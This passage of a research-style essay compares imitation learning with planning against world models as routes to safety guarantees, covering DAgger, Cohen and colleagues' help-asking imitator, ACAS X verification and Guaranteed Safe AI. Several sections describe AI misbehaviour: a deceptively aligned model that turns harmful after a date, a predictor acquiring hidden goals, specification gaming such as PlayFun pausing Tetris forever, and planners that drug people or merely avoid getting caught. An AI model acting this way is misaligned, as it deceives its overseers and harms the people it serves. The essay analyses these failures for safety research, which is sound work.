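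This comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because the two bounds use different error rates. In the second bound, ε is the error rate in the situations that the policy gets itself into, where a rate of 0.0001 may be much harder to reach. DAgger also needs more training rounds as u and T grow, and during those rounds somebody has to let a half-trained policy make mistakes. A more serious problem is that the worst possible mistake determines u. The demonstrator can correct a drift toward the curb within a second or two, but nobody can undo pulling out in front of a truck, so the guarantee is weakest for the events that a safety case most needs to exclude.

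### When the penalty for long tasks disappears

These results seemed to show that plain behavior cloning must do badly on long tasks. Foster and colleagues found that much depends on how developers train the policy. They analyzed training that maximizes the sum of log π(a | h, g), as behavior cloning usually does. Suppose the training procedure chooses among N policies using n recorded runs, and no run can earn a total reward above R. Then, except with a small probability η, the policy's expected reward falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

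8R ln(2N/η)/n.

The number of decisions in a run does not appear in the bound on the imitator's shortfall, because the proof compares whole runs. The imitator and the demonstrator pass through the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance of at least one disagreement is the same whichever of them is acting. Recordings of the demonstrator are therefore enough to estimate that chance. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

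For this to hold, one of the N policies must match the demonstrator exactly, and the demonstrator must always do the same thing in the same situation. The policy must use the same parameters at every step, since otherwise N grows rapidly with the length of the run and the penalty for longer runs returns. R must not grow with length either. If every step can earn or lose something, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T. If R equals T and the demonstrator's actions vary in the same situation, as people's sometimes do, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of T.

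The older bound still holds. A policy with an error rate of 0.0001 per step can take 100 bad steps in a run of 1,000. The new result describes how quickly adding recordings lowers the chance that the policy leaves the demonstrator's path at all.

For a safety case, the natural reward is 1 for a trip without B and 0 for a trip with it, so R is 1 and the shortfall is exactly q − p. With a million candidate policies and η set at 1%, the formula guarantees a gap of at most one in a million after about 150 million recorded trips. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so guaranteeing the same gap for a real vehicle would take more trips, although the network might reach it with fewer.

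The penalty also returns when no available policy matches the demonstrator. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the usual training can then produce a policy whose distance from the demonstrator grows with the length of the sequence, even though a much closer policy was available. One common cause of the mismatch is missing memory. If a driver crosses because the worker nodded ten seconds ago, and the network receives only the last two seconds of video, no setting of its parameters will reproduce the decision. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that some method can always avoid the growth, but the one they give requires too much computation to use in practice. They also prove that no method that only adds up a loss for each step can avoid it.

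### Steering is harder to copy than words

A policy that chooses among separate actions, such as words or chess moves, can match the demonstrator exactly most of the time. But a steering angle can take any value in a range, so a policy that sets one will nearly always be off by a fraction of a degree. Counting exact disagreements, as Foster and colleagues do, would then make every run a failure. For actions like steering, the case for safety depends instead on whether small errors die out or grow.

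An imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems where any disturbance soon fades, both without control and under the demonstrator's control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) constructs problems of this kind in which the error in operation after T steps is at least 1.05ᵀ times the error achievable on the demonstrations, apart from a constant factor and up to a ceiling. That multiplier is about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

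Two different systems, each with its own demonstrator, fit the same demonstrations. Corrections that stabilize one system destabilize the other, and the learner can't determine which system it is controlling. Applying no control would keep both systems stable, but it would not be imitation. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, random control inputs eventually did better than every policy that had learned from the demonstrator.

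The proof applies to a policy that responds smoothly to the current state alone and has either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system works and can't practice or ask the demonstrator questions. Robot developers already use methods that break some of these conditions. With *action chunking*, a policy commits to several actions at a time. A *diffusion policy* draws its actions from a distribution whose shape can change with the situation. In the simulation, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than plain behavior cloning, and chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error further. Varied demonstrations also help because they show how to recover from small deviations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both action chunking and varied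 demonstrations.

Some systems are unstable, like a broom balanced on a hand. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for these systems, no way of learning from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in the shortfall unless the recordings are varied enough. These are worst cases. The walking robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions, but its shortfall didn't grow. A developer would have to let the policy drive to find out which kind of system the vehicle is.

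### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also agree with the demonstrator for the wrong reason. Suppose that in most recordings of road works, the car ahead has already begun to move when the driver responds to the worker's wave. A network could predict the driver's action very well from the movement of the car ahead alone. The delivery vehicle would then stay still when the worker waved it on at the front of the line, and it would follow a car that ran the red light.

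de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe this problem with the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy that can see the light may learn to brake only when the light is on. It scores well on the recordings, where the light and the braking always go together. On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy has no cue to brake for a pedestrian. A policy with the dashboard masked out has to find the real reason and drives better.

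The wrong cue is often the demonstrator's previous action, because people tend to go on doing what they were just doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls reliance on this cue the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which other researchers trained two driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave one of them the car's recent path as an extra input. That policy predicted held-out demonstrations better, but when it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, though the results varied widely).

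The standard check on a trained model is to test it on recordings held back from training, and here that check favored the model that drove worse. This weakens a safety case built on comparison with recorded drivers. More data may help, but not reliably. When de Haan and colleagues let policies also observe the previous action in simple control tasks and Atari games, some needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, and others never did as well.

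Breaking the link between the cue and the action is more effective. De Haan and colleagues train one network to act on any chosen subset of the possible cues. They find situations in which different subsets lead to different actions, ask the demonstrator what to do in those situations, and keep the subset that best matches the answers. This takes far fewer questions than DAgger. For the delivery vehicle, a few staged scenes in which the worker waves and the car ahead stays put might be enough to identify the right cue, but someone would first have to suspect that the policy is relying on the car ahead. If no demonstrator is available, the developer can let the candidate policies act and compare their rewards, but then policies that rely on the wrong cues will also drive the vehicle.

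### An imitator that asks for help

DAgger assumes the policy can make mistakes in training and start again. A vehicle on a public road can't always do that. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an imitator that learns in a single run and can query the demonstrator throughout.

The imitator begins with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so candidates that predicted the action well gain weight. Before each decision, it ranks the candidates by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number the developer chooses. For each possible action, the imitator finds the *lowest* probability that any selected candidate assigns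 to it, and takes the action with that probability. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator lets the demonstrator decide.

Suppose the delivery vehicle has three serious candidate models of a human driver as the worker waves. Under these models, the probability that the driver would cross is 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and the probability of waiting is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The vehicle takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it, so it crosses with probability 0.2, waits with probability 0.1 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.7. At an ordinary red light, the models might all give waiting a probability between 0.98 and 0.99, and the vehicle would ask for help about once in a hundred times.

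If the true demonstrator is among the serious candidates, the imitator never takes an action on its own with higher probability than the demonstrator would. The imitator asks the demonstrator to decide with probability θ, and including those decisions, the total probability of any action is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. These factors multiply over a long run, so a guarantee about whole runs requires θ to shrink.

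Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true demonstrator stays among the serious candidates forever, where w is its prior weight. They also prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run is at most Aα⁻³(24/w + 12), where A is the number of possible actions. The imitator therefore asks less and less often, though it may never stop altogether. The main theorem bounds the probability that the imitator causes a bad event while the true demonstrator remains a serious candidate. This bound falls toward zero as the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event falls toward zero.

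The bound falls extremely slowly as the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event falls. One example has two possible actions, 1,000 steps, a prior weight of one half and α = 0.005, which keeps the true demonstrator among the candidate models with 99% probability. In that case, the bound drops below 1, and so begins to exclude anything, only when the demonstrator's probability is less than one in a number with about 43,000 digits. No human driver's record comes close to that. The theorem shows that borrowed safety is possible in principle without restarts, but it can't supply a figure for a safety case.

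The imitator may do far better in practice than the theorem guarantees. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, giving the imitator about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of the steps on which a client needed a restaurant. Clients would leave if they became confident that the recommendations no longer followed their tastes, but none did. If the candidates began with equal weights, the theorem's limit on the total of θ³ for this setup is about 10⁵⁰, which is far too large to predict that the imitator would ask so seldom.

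The design also offers a defense against deceptive alignment. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post introducing the work, explains that the imitator asks for help when plausible models disagree. Suppose one model predicts people perfectly until some date and then predicts a harmful action. An accurate model gives that action a low probability, so the imitator uses the lower probability and asks for help. The post adds that removing such deceptive models may still be difficult in practice. A single neural network supplies only one set of predictions, so a developer would have to approximate the list of plausible models, perhaps with several separately trained networks. If all of them learned to watch the car ahead instead of the worker, they would agree and the vehicle wouldn't ask for help.

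The assumption that the true demonstrator is on the list rules out that possibility in the theory. Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption is often unrealistic, because any computer model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. The developer must also set α well below w without knowing w. A smaller α makes the imitator safer, but also makes it consider more candidates and ask more often. Finally, the world must respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it. Other drivers might break that condition by treating a driverless vehicle differently from one with a human driver.

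Each question takes up a person's time, and a fleet needs enough people to answer whenever many vehicles become uncertain at once, as they might on the first day of major road works. In the theory, answers are also immediate. The delivery vehicle can wait for an answer at the red light, but if its candidates begin to disagree when it is halfway across the junction, in the path of crossing traffic, it needs one within about a second.

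## The case for planning against an explicit world model

When an imitating vehicle waits at a red light, its developer can compare that action with what people did, but can't find out what the vehicle predicted would happen. Defenders of planning want access to such predictions. If an agent chooses actions by predicting their results, people can check the predictions and the choice separately.

### Two claims in place of one

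*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) splits the safety claim into two parts. The developer must show that the agent's world model represents its changing surroundings well enough, and that the agent's actions are safe given the model. For the delivery vehicle, the developer must first show that the model locates the worker and the crossing cars correctly and predicts where they will go. The developer must then show that the vehicle crosses only when the model predicts a clear junction and the specification permits crossing.

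The claim about actions is usually easier to establish, because ordinary software can check a proposed path against the model, and engineers know how to verify such software. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the model. Jha and colleagues illustrate this with the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unspecified object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier movements, so it never predicted her path across the road, and no planner using that model could have reliably avoided her.

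The model can be conservative rather than exact, or "safely approximate" in the words of Jha and colleagues, as long as every action it classifies as safe is safe. For example, the delivery vehicle's model might assume that the worker could step in any direction at any moment. The vehicle would sometimes wait when it could have crossed, but it would not hit a worker who stepped backward unexpectedly. A model can also include objects that nobody has seen. If a parked truck blocks the view, the model can add a possible car behind it, and the planner has to choose a path that is safe whether or not the car exists.

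Jha and colleagues argue that additions like this can't make the model less safe, because they only remove options. That is true as long as a safe option remains. A vehicle halfway across the junction still has to do something if its model rules out every action, including stopping.

People must also be able to interpret the model's variables. A planner can work with variables learned during training, but people write safety requirements about things like pedestrians, such as "don't hit a pedestrian". To check such a requirement, a reviewer needs a model that represents pedestrians and their positions fairly directly. If the model holds only a list of learned numbers, someone has to build a translator that identifies pedestrians from those numbers, and the safety argument then has to account for the translator's mistakes.

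Jha and colleagues propose testing the model while the vehicle is driving by using it to predict what each sensor will detect next. A large error means that a sensor has failed, the model is wrong or the world has changed unexpectedly. Small errors are reassuring unless the vision system consistently misses something. If it can't detect red cars, the model will contain none and predict none, and the errors will stay small until the vehicle hits one. Developers have to find such faults beforehand. One way is to generate a simulated world, show it to the vision system and compare the model that the system builds with the original.

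### How far an accurate model limits harm

Suppose a planner finds a plan of T steps that causes harm with probability p according to the model. Suppose also that, at every step, the model's prediction of the next state differs from reality by at most ε in *total variation*. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event, the same measure as δ in the argument for imitation. The plan's real probability of harm is then at most

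p + Tε.

To see why, suppose the plan runs in the model and in the world side by side. While both are in the same state, we can pair their random outcomes so that they move to different states with probability at most ε at each step. The probability that they separate within T steps is therefore at most Tε. If they never separate, harm occurs in both or in neither. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the real probability of harm exceeds the predicted one by at most 0.01, so a plan with a predicted probability of 0.002 has a real probability of at most 0.012.

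An imitator's chance of leaving the demonstrator's path grows in the same way, so planning has no advantage there. But a planner's world model can be tested against behavior that an imitator shouldn't copy. For example, a recording of a reckless driver is useful for checking whether the model predicts the consequences of reckless driving. The planner can also search for a plan with a smaller p than people achieve, whereas the case for imitation starts from the demonstrators' own rate of harm.

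Requiring the bound to hold at every step is very strict, because a low average error isn't enough. A model that is exactly right in 9,999 out of 10,000 situations and completely wrong in the other has an average error of 0.0001, but a plan that passes through that one situation has no useful guarantee. The planner chooses its plan after the developer has checked the model, so the bound must hold for every plan the planner might choose. A search for good predicted results can also favor plans that exploit the model's errors.

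Checking even one situation takes a lot of data. Suppose the model rules out some event. To be 95% confident that the event happens less than once in 10,000 times, a developer needs about 30,000 independent observations of the same action in the same kind of situation, all without the event. Long trips are harder still. If the vehicle makes ten decisions a second, 100 steps last only ten seconds. An hour contains 36,000 steps, so if ε is one in 10,000, the bound Tε is 3.6, which excludes nothing because no probability is above 1. To add at most one in a million to the probability of harm over 100 steps, ε would have to be one in a hundred million.

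Total variation also penalizes harmless errors. If the model predicts with certainty that the worker will be 1.50 m from the curb, and the worker is always at 1.51 m, the error is 1, the largest possible. A conservative model avoids this problem by predicting a region instead of a point. Suppose the real next state falls outside the predicted region with probability at most ε at each step, and the plan avoids harm for every state inside it. The real probability of harm over T steps is then at most Tε, even if the developer doesn't know how likely each state in the region is. The developer can base the region on physical limits, such as how fast a person can run, but the bound ε still has to hold at every step.

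### Rules and optimization in the cockpit

Engineers have used both hand-written rules and planning to prevent mid-air collisions, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Regulators worldwide require it on large passenger and cargo aircraft. Its intended successor is ACAS X, developed under the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

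*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes how both systems work. TCAS extends the two aircraft's current paths in straight lines and estimates when they will be closest and how far apart they will be then. If the time and the distance are both small, it works out what would happen if the pilot climbed or descended, assuming the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. It picks the direction that gives more separation, then the lowest climb or descent rate that gives enough separation. Many further rules compensate for sensor errors and varied pilot responses, and govern when to strengthen or reverse the advice.

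People can in principle read those rules, but *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, found that the justification for some of TCAS's rules had been lost. The rules also relied on pilots behaving as expected. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one pilot followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend while TCAS was advising a climb, and the other descended as TCAS advised. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advice, but its logic did not allow that. Engineers later modified the logic for this situation.

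For ACAS X, engineers wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and a list of penalties. The penalty is very large for a near midair collision (two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically) and small for an alert, with an extra penalty for reversing an alert. A computer then calculates the best advice by *dynamic programming*. It starts at the moment of possible collision, where the penalty for each relative altitude is already set, and steps backward in time. At each earlier state, it adds the immediate penalty for each action to the probability-weighted average penalty of the states that might follow, and keeps the action with the lowest total. The model can have as many as 10 million states, but the calculation takes about ten minutes on a desktop computer.

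The result is a table of about 300 megabytes. Once a second during flight, ACAS X estimates where the aircraft are and looks up its advice in the table, so most of its planning is done before takeoff. Reviewers can read the model and cost function that produced the table, though the table itself is too large for anyone to read in full.

ACAS X weighs the danger of a near collision against the disturbance of an alert by giving each a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 for a near collision and 1 for an alert. If an alert would cut the risk of a near collision from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the expected penalty is 10 without an alert and 2 with one, so the system alerts. If it would cut the risk from one in 20,000 to one in 200,000, the expected penalty is 0.5 without an alert and 1.05 with one, so the system does not alert.

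Kochenderfer and colleagues compared TCAS and ACAS X in simulated encounters, because real near collisions are too rare for a good comparison. The risk of a near midair collision was 0.0896 times the risk with no system when aircraft used TCAS, and 0.0480 times when they used ACAS X, a little over half as much. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts overall. Where aircraft were deliberately passing 500 feet apart vertically, a common and safe procedure, ACAS X issued 18,598 alerts and TCAS issued 42,079.

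ACAS X did worse than TCAS when aircraft were approaching parallel runways, issuing 2,783 more alerts, an increase of more than a third. The engineers had not included parallel approaches in the model, so the optimization did not treat two aircraft flying side by side as normal. A simplified version of ACAS X shows even more clearly how a modeling assumption affects behavior. In its model, pilots always took exactly five seconds to respond, so the system gave no alert when less than five seconds remained. When the model allowed faster responses, the system gave those late alerts too. The full model includes a wide variety of delays.

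Both faults had identifiable causes, and engineers can correct such causes and recalculate the table without writing new rules for every case. But people still have to decide what the system should do. The ACAS X team went through six rounds of simulation, expert review and adjustment, much of it about which alerts pilots would accept.

European law now allows large aircraft to carry either ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, or the latest TCAS, according to FlightGlobal.

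### Checking the table against a proof

Dynamic programming finds the best advice for the model and objective it is given, but it doesn't show that following the advice prevents a collision. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) set out to determine when following the advice does prevent one.

They couldn't verify the table directly, because that would involve at least half a trillion cases, according to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021). Instead, they took each piece of advice, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and considered every path an aircraft could take while obeying it. They drew a disk around the aircraft with the dimensions of a near midair collision, 500 feet in radius and extending 100 feet above and below. Any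 position the moving disk could sweep over was potentially unsafe for the other aircraft, and the remaining positions formed a *safe region*.

Jeannin and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that no near midair collision can occur if every piece of advice satisfies its safe-region condition. The proof assumes that the other aircraft flies in a straight line at constant speed, that the pilot's own aircraft doesn't turn, and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a stated acceleration. One version assumes the pilot responds immediately, and another allows a delay. They built their model independently of the one used to produce the ACAS X table, so an error in the designers' model would not automatically recur in the check.

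They then compared the safe regions for an immediate response with a July 2014 version of the table. They examined 4,461,600 states in which two aircraft were flying head-on and ACAS X had not yet given any advice. In 44,306 of them, or about 1%, the table's advice failed the safety condition. In 11,524 of these, the aircraft were already too close for any advice to work. In the other 32,782, different advice would have been safe.

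In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 200 feet per second, so they pass each other after 20 seconds. The other aircraft is 600 feet higher and descending at 25 feet per second, while the pilot's own aircraft is climbing at 33. If both carry on, they reach the same altitude after about ten seconds, while still nearly 2,000 feet apart, and the pilot's aircraft is 560 feet above the other when they pass. But the table's advice is "do not climb". If the pilot follows it and levels off, the aircraft gains only about 70 more feet while the other descends 500, and the two nearly collide, passing roughly 30 feet apart instead of 560.

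ACAS X might still have prevented this, because it can strengthen or reverse its advice a second later. The check looked only at the first advice. It also rejected cases in which the designers had deliberately postponed a disruptive alert until it was clearly necessary. The 32,782 states are therefore cases for engineers to investigate, not a count of collisions. The ACAS X team had already found some of the problems through simulation and planned to correct them.

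Passing the check also does not guarantee safety if the other aircraft turns. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), the same team's follow-up on a newer table, states that the proof also assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and does not cover another aircraft that has its own collision avoidance system. The 2021 work drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight, and treats the encounter as a game in which that aircraft makes its own decisions.

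### Guaranteed Safe AI

Collision avoidance suits this approach because a few numbers, such as distance, height and speed, describe most of what matters. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending the approach to AI in general. Its framework adds a verifier to a mathematical world model and a safety specification. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

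The paper ranks the options for each part by how demanding they are. For the world model, the lowest level is having none. Higher levels include a simulator that a network learned and nobody can read, causal models that human experts have fully audited, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Specifications range from nothing explicit to a full account of everything people might want in any context. Verification ranges from no quantitative guarantee, through increasingly thorough testing and statistical bounds, to formal proof.

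A developer can therefore be strong on one scale and weak on another. ACAS X has a model that experts can audit and a specification written as numerical penalties, but most of the evidence for the complete system comes from simulation, and the proofs cover only part of it. For the delivery vehicle, experts could probably agree on equations for how a car brakes, but they have no comparable equations for what a worker means by a wave.

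One response is to learn much of the world model. Yoshua Bengio, a coauthor of the framework, leads such a project at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true, including statements about the harm an action might cause. The worry is that a network trained on human writing could acquire goals and skew its predictions to serve them.

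The design tries to prevent this by using training data that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of repeating it. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects its answers have on the world. Separate code withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that giving it would raise the chance of harm too much compared with staying silent.

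The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction. The probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most

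C × R.

If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. The theorem doesn't supply these values. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they have in mind would take many coordinated underestimates of risk, or very large ones. They expect C to be modest because training never rewards a predictor for causing harm. A skeptic could reply that a network might develop a hidden goal anyway, which would coordinate its errors. They answer that such a pattern could become common only by accident, which is plausible, but the theorem assumes this rather than proving it.

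The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, such as a single wrong prediction that the junction is clear, which could kill someone without any coordination. It measures safety against the best conclusions that the data support, and the data may not be sufficient to recognize a hazard. The theorem therefore addresses whether a learned model might mislead people on purpose, but the developer still has to show that the model is accurate enough for the vehicle's streets. The project is at an early stage. The paper gives requirements for converting ordinary text into suitable data but no finished method, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) only proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

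### When proof becomes cheap

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the most direct attempt to build the framework's tools, a program called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple originally led. The program's first plan, from 2024, had two aims. The first was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and the second was to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions.

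That plan has changed considerably. ARIA (2025) said in an interview that it had stopped the program's machine learning part because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the needed abilities soon. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the program's revised plan, redirects the £18 million set aside for that part to tools for mathematical modeling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the program, also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. The program will run until the end of 2027 and is concentrating first on cybersecurity. ARIA announces on its *Safeguarded AI* page eight new projects, worth £22 million, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use.

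Software is a sensible place to start, because a program's code already defines much of what it will do. Ammann cites an earlier US project in which verified components in real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers. The main obstacle was the human effort needed to prove anything about a large system.

AI is removing that obstacle quickly. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It took up to three days on some of them, and a computer checked its proofs in the formal language Lean. AI agents now write computer-checked proofs of much larger results. People can rely on such a proof without trusting the agents that wrote it, because a much simpler program checks every step.

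This makes several laborious precautions more practical for planning. Engineers could formally verify each new version of ACAS X against its safe regions after every change to the table. They could also allow for a range of maneuvers by the other aircraft, instead of assuming it flies straight, and use AI to find the longer proof. Ammann also wants AI to search for *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A certificate for a power grid might be a function that assigns a number to each state of the grid, where the number always falls as the controller acts. Checking that the number always falls proves that the controller returns the grid to a stable state, however complicated the controller is.

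None of this shows that the model or specification is right. In pure mathematics, a proof only has to follow from the stated definitions and axioms. A proof about a vehicle also relies on claims about brakes, drivers and road workers, which a proof checker accepts as given. AI might quickly prove that the delivery vehicle meets a specification that forbids only collisions, but the vehicle could still run red lights.

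Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on specifications and assumptions as proof becomes easier. He wants tools that help people audit them by finding edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. Such tools could show the developer a simulated junction where the vehicle crosses on red with nobody directing traffic. The developer would then have to decide whether that is acceptable and, if not, who is authorized to wave the vehicle through. The model would also need to recognize those people reliably, and evidence that it does has to come from real streets.

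## Whether planning magnifies errors in the model and the goal

A world model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about the plan the vehicle carries out. The planner picks the plan with the best predicted outcome, and a plan's prediction can be the best because the plan is good or because the model is wrong about it. Defenders of imitation argue that planning therefore selects for errors in its model and its goal. Defenders of planning accept that this can happen but think engineers can control it.

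### Why the winning plan disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, analyzed this problem for people who rank options by their estimated value. Suppose several plans are equally good, and a model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The planner picks the plan with the highest score. Because the plans are equally good, this is the one with the largest error in its favor. On average, the model overrates the chosen plan by 0.85σ among three plans, about 1.5σ among 10 and 3.2σ among 1,000. The error grows more slowly as plans are added, roughly as σ√(2 ln N) for N plans, and reaches about 4.9σ among a million.

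Suppose every path open to the delivery vehicle passes 1 m from the road worker, and the model's predictions of that distance have a standard deviation of 20 cm. The largest predicted distance will be about 1.3 m among 10 paths and about 1.65 m among 1,000. If the specification requires 1.5 m, any single path has a 0.6% chance of wrongly appearing to meet it. The chance that at least one path does so is 6% among 10 paths and 99.8% among 1,000.

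The problem is smaller when the plans differ more in actual quality, because good plans then get the top score more often, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their simulations. An error that affects all plans equally doesn't change which one scores highest, although it can still make an unsafe plan appear to meet a fixed limit. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) found that 35% to 83% of the variation in its models' scoring errors was shared across plans in this way. However, a planner's search tends to end among plans with nearly equal scores, where the errors they don't share determine which one is chosen.

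### Searching harder against a learned model

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured the effect in a simulated maze, where a robot had to reach places shown in pictures. At 720 points, a planner adjusted the robot's actions for up to 90 steps to improve the outcome predicted by a learned model. The researchers then executed the actions in the simulator. The real error, a measure of how far the robot ended from its goal, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted error fell throughout, and the gap between prediction and reality nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

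The same model was still useful for comparing ordinary actions. It picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance, but this fell to 12% when the eight sequences came from a long search.

More search can also help. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined failed plans by checking whether the model scored a known solution higher than everything the planner had tried. In a block-pushing task, one model did so in 29 of 34 failures, so in those cases the planner had not searched enough. In all 67 failures on a set of robot-arm tasks, the planner had found a plan that the same kind of model scored at least as highly as the known solution.

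On the robot-arm tasks, Jia and colleagues got better results without the model. They averaged the 30 stretches of demonstration that best matched the start and the goal, and executing that average solved 127 of 168 new tasks. Using the model to choose among the same 30 stretches solved at most 87. This is good evidence for imitation, but the averaging method relied on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and it solved only 13 tasks without that information.

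When the researchers degraded the block-pushing models by storing their numbers less precisely, most failures then came from misjudged plans. The harm from searching harder therefore depends on how large the model's errors are compared with the real differences between plans. Searching harder also doesn't always cause this harm. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners that used learned models and found that they all overestimated how well their plans would work, by similar amounts. It found no evidence that the planner with the stronger optimizer exploited the model more.

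### When the goal leaves something out

The goal can also be wrong. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a program called PlayFun that paused Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. Its goal treated losing as bad but did not include the requirement, which a person would take for granted, that the game should continue. Under that goal, a permanent pause was better than any move that led to a loss. This is *specification gaming*, which means satisfying a goal as written in a way that its writers did not intend.

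The delivery vehicle could do something similar if its specification required it to cross quickly and prohibited only collisions. An accurate world model would predict that drivers on the crossing road will brake if the vehicle edges out in front of them. The planner could then create a gap by forcing them to stop. An imitator would rarely do this because the recorded drivers it learned from rarely do.

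A goal learned from people can still contain errors that planning magnifies. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained a network to score the behavior of a simulated robot arm, using human judgments about which of two clips was better. A planner then searched for actions with high scores. Its world model was the exact simulator, so any error it exploited had to be in the goal. The planner started from a policy cloned from demonstrations, and that policy opened a drawer in all 10 of its own runs. When the planner searched hard for actions that scored well on the learned goal, it opened the drawer in none of 20 runs. When it searched hard using the true goal, it did better than the cloned policy.

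The learned score passed the usual test by agreeing with 97% of the human judgments held back from training. Its weakness was in the 55 of 300 pairs of clips that the person could not tell apart. A planner chooses between such close cases, so the score has to rank them correctly. In the failed runs, the arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. On a different task, opening a window, searching harder against a learned score helped.

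Errors in the goal become more serious as the model improves, because the planner gets better at achieving a goal that leaves out something its developer wanted. A planner that exploits mistakes in its model, by contrast, usually fails at its task, and its developer notices.

### Byrnes's argument that search is ruthless

Byrnes applies this worry to all very capable AI in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Random actions would never achieve feats such as inventing new sciences or running innovative companies for years without human help, he argues, so something must explain how an AI finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks that in practice the AI must either imitate skilled people or have goals and search for actions that achieve them, through planning, reinforcement learning or both.

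An agent that plans by search is ruthless by default because it looks for whatever works, while an imitator isn't, because the people it copies mostly aren't. A planner's goal of not lying becomes a goal of not getting caught, and a planner with the goal of making someone happy might drug them. Programmers would have to prevent this deliberately, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how.

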